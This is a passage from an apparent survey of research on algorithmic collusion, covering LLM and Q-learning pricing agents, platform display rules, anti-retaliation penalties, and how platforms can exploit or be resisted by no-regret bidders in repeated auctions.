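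A price war would have deterred the cheater and earned more than matching it. In each run, however, the model tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses, so the training had almost nothing to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one response in ten with a price war, the model learned to use it, but mostly in situations like those where they had forced it. Table-based Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they had about 30 times as much experience. The strategies a language model learns through reinforcement learning thus depend heavily on what it already tends to do.

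Tran and Yu applied the same test to nine prompted pricing models, and only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Fish and colleagues had argued that models punish price cuts partly because sellers' prices tended to follow the rival's earlier prices. Tran and Yu cast doubt on that evidence by finding the same pattern in a model that had no reason to punish, because its prompt asked only for current profit. Fish and colleagues' other evidence is stronger. When they inserted a note about avoiding price wars into a model's plans, the model raised its price by about 0.04 on average. Concern about price wars can therefore affect prices even if models seldom punish a price cut.

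The second market in Tran and Yu's study is closer to a platform. Traders who know an asset's value place orders with a market maker, which sets the price by a fixed rule. After training against its own copies, the small model ordered a quantity equal to the value in its prompt. In one version of the market, this raised profits to 15% above the competitive level, at the market maker's expense. The model ordered the same way when it traded alone, so the profits came from this way of ordering rather than from cooperation.

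These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and neither market is an auction. Other research trains larger or more specialised models but doesn't address the same question. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on the buyer's own gain learned to negotiate lower prices at the seller's expense. *LBM* (2026) describes a language model trained entirely on existing data to bid in advertising auctions. Rivals in such data cannot react to a new bid, so this training doesn't expose a bidder to retaliation.

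### When the agents differ

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, whereas competing companies may use different models and prompts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences matter in a pricing market without an auction. Their sellers were prompted versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. "Patient" sellers were told to consider long-run profits, while "short-sighted" ones considered only immediate profits.

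| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
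| Five patient models | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the earlier point that collusion depends on foresight and on noticing deviations. Differences in model size did not help customers. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to reach high prices than two models of the same size.

Keppo and colleagues say that pairing a language model with a Q-learner disrupts collusion entirely. But when the Q-learner kept learning, prices were still 8% above the competitive level. That is slightly more than with unequal data, which they say only partially weakens collusion. Prices also rose when the number of sellers went from two to three, so an additional competitor does not always lower prices.

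Other experiments also show that diversity among sellers does not reliably prevent collusion. Agrawal and colleagues found that groups of sellers using different models were not always less collusive than groups using one. Bichler and colleagues paired a seller that chose single prices with one that assigned probabilities to prices. The first set a high price, the second learned to stay just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win some sales. Both sellers' prices could remain above cost, even though sellers of the second type had competed prices down when they faced each other.

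The pricing results suggest that bids on a platform may recover if advertisers differ in patience or information, but probably not if they only use models of different sizes. Fish and colleagues did not test this in their auction, where both bidders in every run had the same model, value and prompt.

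## Platforms that adapt their rules to learning bidders

In most of the cases so far, the platform set its rules and the learners adjusted to them. Some platforms also tried to influence the bidding, for example by disclosing the lowest winning bid, training bidders with minimum bids or raising commissions. A platform that knows how its bidders learn can choose its rules based on the behaviour those rules will eventually produce. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a rule and the followers respond to it. As the leader, the platform can reduce waste or take the bidders' share.

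### A platform that learns which sellers to display

Many online marketplaces decide which sellers shoppers see, so they can reward low prices with visibility. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a platform to do this while two sellers learned their prices by Q-learning. The platform hides any seller whose price exceeds a threshold. The sellers choose among five prices from 0.95 to 2.10, and each product again costs 1 to make. Demand follows the same formula as in Zhao and Berman's marketplace when every shopper compares both products.

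Training repeats four steps:

1. The platform's program picks a threshold, which is either a single number or depends on the two prices on offer.
2. Both sellers start learning from scratch and set prices under this rule for 50,000 periods. The platform receives no reward during this time.
3. The sellers stop learning and exploring. For 30 periods, the platform's reward is consumer surplus.
4. The program adjusts its rule, and the next round begins. There are about 1,000 rounds in all.

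The platform has to wait for its reward because a rule's immediate effect can be misleading. At any given prices, shoppers do better if they see both sellers, but a platform that always shows both gives the sellers no extra reason to cut prices. When Brero and colleagues rewarded the platform in every period instead, it did no better than the best rule earlier researchers had designed by hand.

Showing only the cheaper seller raised consumer surplus compared with no intervention, and a version that also used past prices raised it further. The learned thresholds raised it more than either rule, to nearly the maximum of about 0.94 per shopper. Rules that show a single seller take away choice, so by the demand formula they cannot raise surplus above about 0.77 per shopper unless the seller sells at a loss.

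Under the learned thresholds, both sellers stayed on display and charged about 1.24, the lowest available price above cost. The table compares this price with the competitive price and the price that Q-learning sellers reached in Zhao and Berman's simulations. The amounts are per 100 shoppers, calculated from the demand formula without commission.

| Price of both products | Shoppers' surplus | Sellers' profit | Total | Value of sales |
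|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.70, Q-learning without intervention | 51 | 61 | 112 | 148 |
| 1.47, ordinary competition | 72 | 44 | 116 | 139 |
| 1.24, learned display rule | 94 | 23 | 117 | 121 |

The platform pushed the sellers' high prices down to well below the competitive level and cut their profits to about half of what they would have earned under competition. Total surplus barely grew. Shoppers gained because the designers had chosen consumer surplus as the platform's reward. A marketplace that depends on commissions would lose income under this rule, because the value of sales falls.

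A platform with a different goal can use its control over rankings to harm shoppers. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a market where AI agents shop on people's behalf. The platform learned to weight sellers' bids heavily in its rankings. Consumer surplus fell by 27% when only the platform learned and by 37% when the sellers learned too. When only the sellers learned, consumer surplus rose by almost 10%.

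### When the platform does not know the sellers' costs

Brero and colleagues prove that a fixed threshold just above cost brings consumer surplus close to its maximum, but the platform has to know the cost. When they raised the cost from 1 to 1.38 after training, no seller could profitably price below the threshold, and consumer surplus dropped to zero. Thresholds that depended on the posted prices worked much better, if the sellers had sometimes posted random prices during training. The platform learned about as well from the sellers' prices alone as it did with access to their Q-tables.

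*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2022; extended October 2026) sets the cost at either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and only the sellers ever know which. It compares learned rules with a fixed price cap and a simple matching rule. The matching rule hides any seller that charges more than its rival, except that it always shows sellers charging up to 1.31 and always hides those charging more than 1.55.

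| Display rule | Average consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Best fixed cap (1.55) | 0.643 |
| Best matching rule | 0.736 |
| Learned rule, mean of 25 runs | 0.697 |
| Learned rule, median of 25 runs | 0.743 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% on average, but five of the 25 runs ended below the fixed cap, which pulled the average below the matching rule's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues chose the matching rule's two limits by testing every rule of that form on simulated Q-learners, so it is also tuned to how sellers learn. A platform with a good simulator may therefore not need to use reinforcement learning itself.

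The simulator is the weak point of both approaches. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that a platform may exploit errors in its model of the followers and then fail when real followers behave differently. This risk is serious in auctions because Q-learners and regret-minimising bidders can respond in nearly opposite ways to the same payment rule.

### A joint gain from two messages

Another example in the same study shows how a platform can make everyone better off. The platform sells one item to two buyers by making them offers in turn. Buyer A values the item at 0.2 with 80% probability and at 1 otherwise. Buyer B values it at 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. If the platform knows only these probabilities, it maximizes expected welfare by offering the item to B for 0.2 and, if B refuses, giving it to A for free. But when A's value is 1 and B's is 0.4, B takes the item even though A values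 it more.

The platform can instead ask each buyer to report "low" or "high" before it makes an offer. If B reports low, A gets the item for free. If only B reports high, B gets it for 0.2. If both report high, A gets it for 0.4. Neither buyer can gain by lying, and the item always goes to the buyer who values it most. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a platform to maximise welfare while the buyers learned what to report using multiplicative weights, and all 25 runs reached the highest possible welfare of 0.44.

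The platform's reward ignored who got the gain. The table gives average results for honest buyers, calculated from the example.

| | Buyer A | Buyer B | Platform | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers without reports | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.380 |
| Offers based on reports, prices 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.440 |
| Offers based on reports, prices 0.14 and 0.5 | 0.230 | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.440 |

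At the study's prices, B ends up slightly worse off. The last row lowers B's price and raises A's, which turns the higher welfare into a joint gain. (When A's value is low, it earns the same from either report. A small charge for reporting high would give it a reason to be honest.)

### A penalty on threats

Platforms can also change the learners instead of the market. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a method called CURB, which changes the sellers' reward so that they stop punishing each other. It compares how a seller sets prices after its rival has undercut with how it sets them otherwise. The difference between the two patterns is their total variation distance,

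D = ½ Σ_a |P(a after an undercut) − P(a otherwise)|,

where P(a) is the probability of choosing price a. Suppose a seller normally charges a high price 90% of the time and a low one 10% of the time, but switches to 20% and 80% after an undercut. D is then ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. A seller that ignores its rival's behaviour has a D of 0. CURB subtracts λD from the profit in every round, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

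For two sellers and a large enough λ, learning provably cannot settle on an equilibrium in which threats of punishment sustain high prices. But the sellers might both charge the monopoly price unconditionally, which the penalty doesn't discourage. CURB therefore adds invented experiences to each seller's training, in which the seller undercuts its rival, earns extra profit and suffers no retaliation. This addition has no theoretical guarantee.

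In the table, a collusion index of 0 means the profit of the one-round equilibrium, and 1 means the monopoly profit.

| Training | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 | 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform shows only the cheaper seller | 1.45 | 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Same, but past prices also count | 1.52 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.003 |

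The comparison somewhat favours CURB, because the researchers switched off the display rules before they measured prices. A penalty of 0.05 had almost no effect. This makes sense because D is at most 1, so the penalty takes less from each seller than the roughly 0.11 per round it gains by charging a monopoly price instead of a competitive one. CURB also worked with three sellers at a λ of 0.5, with neural-network learners, and in a market where firms choose quantities.

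These results don't show that threats had kept prices high. The penalty alone reduced the collusion index only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly reduced it. The penalty also discourages every response to a rival's price cut, including the ordinary competitive response that Tran and Yu described.

CURB would not help against the low bids in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auction. The bidders there have no memory, so D is always zero. The method also requires access to the learners' training, which a platform has only if it supplies its advertisers' bidding software. Outside firms that submit their own bids have little reason to accept a penalty that lowers their profits.

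### How a platform can exploit a mean-based bidder

A platform can increase its revenue without access to a bidder's training if it knows roughly how the bidder learns. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that a platform can earn almost the full value the bidder places on the items if the bidder is mean-based, meaning that it nearly always picks the bid that has performed best so far.

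Their example has one buyer, whose value in each round is 0.25 half of the time, 0.50 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Over 1,200 rounds the items are worth 600 to the buyer on average. A platform with a fixed price can collect at most 300 of that, which it does by charging 0.25, 0.50 or 1.

Now let the buyer bid either 0, which never wins, or 1, which always wins. The platform gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and charges 1 for the last 600. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of its values and bids 1 for as long as that has earned more in total than bidding 0:

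- With a value of 1, it never makes a loss, so it buys throughout.
- With a value of 0.50, it gains 0.50 per purchase in the first half and loses 0.50 per purchase in the second. Its credit lasts until the final round.
- With a value of 0.25, it gains 0.25 per purchase and then loses 0.75, so its credit runs out in round 800.

The platform therefore sells in every round from 601 to 800 and in half of the remaining 400, or 400 rounds in total. The buyer has no external regret. With a value of 0.50, for instance, it earns zero overall, the same as if it had never bid.

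The platform can take nearly all of the 600 by offering more possible bids, each with its own cheap and expensive periods. It times the periods so that the buyer always buys and finishes with almost no surplus. The platform doesn't need to know how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several bidders.

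This scheme works only if the buyer will bid more than it values the item. A buyer that never overbids is safer, but the platform can still exploit it. In a first-price auction, the platform can start with a minimum price of 0.50 and lower it to 0.25 after 400 rounds. A buyer that values the item at 1 would then do better to bid 0.25, but its past gains from bidding 0.50 keep it at the higher bid until the end. The table compares the outcomes over 1,200 rounds.

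| Pricing | Buyer | Platform | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.25 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fixed price of 0.50 | 150 | 300 | 450 |
| Fixed price of 1 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Free at first, then 1 | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| Minimum price falls from 0.50 to 0.25 | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Full extraction, in the limit | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Whether the buyer loses depends on the fixed price the platform would otherwise have charged. Compared with a fixed price of 0.50, the falling minimum price benefits both sides, because the buyer purchases more items and the two share the extra value. But the buyer's surplus is a third lower than it would be at a fixed price of 0.25. Full extraction is efficient, but the buyer would do at least as well under any fixed price.

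A buyer may go on overpaying for hundreds of rounds because it can't know whether a high price is temporary. Braverman and colleagues note that search engines rarely publish how they set reserve prices. Even an advertiser that is the only bidder on its own brand name may face a minimum price that depends on its past bids.

### Learning rules that resist exploitation

The buyer in the example already had the information it needed to stop overpaying. By round 800 it had learned not to buy when its value was 0.25, but it kept buying when its value was 0.50 because it learned from a separate record for each value. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed a learner that also compares its results at each value with what it would have earned by bidding as it does at lower values. Against such a learner, a platform can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

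Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that almost any regret-minimising algorithm can provide this protection if it learns how to divide the bidder's whole range of values among the possible bids, rather than learning a bid for each value separately. For example, the bidder might bid 0 for the lowest 50% of values, 0.50 for the next 30% and 1 for the top 20%. After each round, the bidder calculates, for each possible bid, how its expected profit would change if that bid had a slightly larger share. The algorithm uses these numbers as rewards to adjust the shares.

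In the example, this leaves the buyer with a single record, which depends on the lowest value at which it still buys. Each free round adds a credit of only 0.25 to that record, and each later round at a price of 1 subtracts 0.75, so the credit runs out in round 800. The buyer then stops buying when its value is 0.25 and, almost immediately afterwards, when its value is 0.50. The platform collects 200 by round 800 and 100 after that, which is no more than a fixed price would bring in. The buyer keeps 200 instead of 150.

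Zhao proves a general version for several bidders. If they all learn this way, the platform's average revenue can exceed that of Myerson's optimal auction only by an amount that shrinks towards zero. That auction, named after the economist Roger Myerson, brings in the most revenue possible from bidders who have a reason to bid honestly. With multiplicative weights and K + 1 possible bids, the excess over T rounds is at most of the order of

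n × √(T log K),

where n is the number of bidders. For 100 bids and a million auctions, this is about 0.002 per bidder and auction if values run from 0 to 1 and we ignore constants. The platform may change the format in every round, provided that a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

To use this defence, bidders need to know how their own values are distributed and to learn after each round what every possible bid would have won and cost. In a first-price auction, they can work this out from the highest competing bid, so they can't use the defence if the platform withholds that bid. The earlier learning algorithm by Braverman and colleagues needs only a bidder's own results, but its guarantee takes longer to become useful.

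The theorem covers only the case where all bidders adopt the method. It caps the platform's revenue but doesn't guarantee the bidders any particular share. Myerson's auction can be wasteful, because its reserve prices leave some items unsold even though a bidder values them. The platform can't exploit the learning of robust bidders, but it keeps its ordinary market power.

### A mediator that recommends bids

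A platform could also advise its bidders. *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (Fu and Lin, 2025) studies a mediator that recommends how to bid in auctions where honest bidding is not the best strategy. Its main examples are first-price auctions and all-pay auctions. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder gets the item.

The mediator publishes a probability distribution over combinations of bidding strategies. Before an auction, it draws one combination and privately recommends to each bidder its own strategy, with instructions such as "bid 0.30 if your value is 0.60", so it does not need to know the bidder's value. A bidder's recommendation may reveal something about the others' strategies. The distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if, even with this information, no bidder expects to gain by bidding differently, whatever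 its value and recommendation.

Bidders follow the mediator's advice only when it is in their interest, so the mediator can't simply organise a cartel. In the opening section's first-price example, a bidder told to bid 0.05 could nearly double its profit from that auction by bidding 0.10, so neither bidder would follow the advice. When values are fixed and known, correlated equilibria in first-price auctions always yield revenue close to the second-highest value, as explained earlier. The mediator can therefore improve results mainly when bidders are unsure of each other's values.

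To find such an equilibrium, the mediator must know how the bidders' values are distributed. Fu and Lin show that a moderate number of samples is enough. To ensure that no bidder can gain more than a small amount by disobeying, the mediator needs a number of samples that grows like

n/ε²

for n bidders and an error of ε in their expected profits, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten bidders and an ε of 0.05, this is 4,000 samples if we also ignore constants. The method works because a bidder's recommended bid never falls as its value rises, except at values too low to win. Without this property, no finite number of samples would be enough.

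The samples have to be values rather than past bids, because inferring values from bids would require assuming that the bidders were already in equilibrium, which learning bidders often are not. Fu and Lin suggest market research, surveys and simulations as sources. Bidders who supplied the samples themselves might distort them to get better recommendations later.

Fu and Lin argue that a mediator could stop the cycles that independent learners fall into and raise revenue or welfare. Every equilibrium that bidders can reach independently is also available to the mediator, so its best option for either goal is at least as good as theirs, though possibly no better. An option that raises revenue may also lower the bidders' profits. Fu and Lin prove how many samples the mediator needs but do not measure the gain in any auction. A platform that already runs its advertisers' bidding software is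 an obvious candidate for mediator, but it also collects the payments, so it has a reason to choose the equilibrium with the highest revenue.
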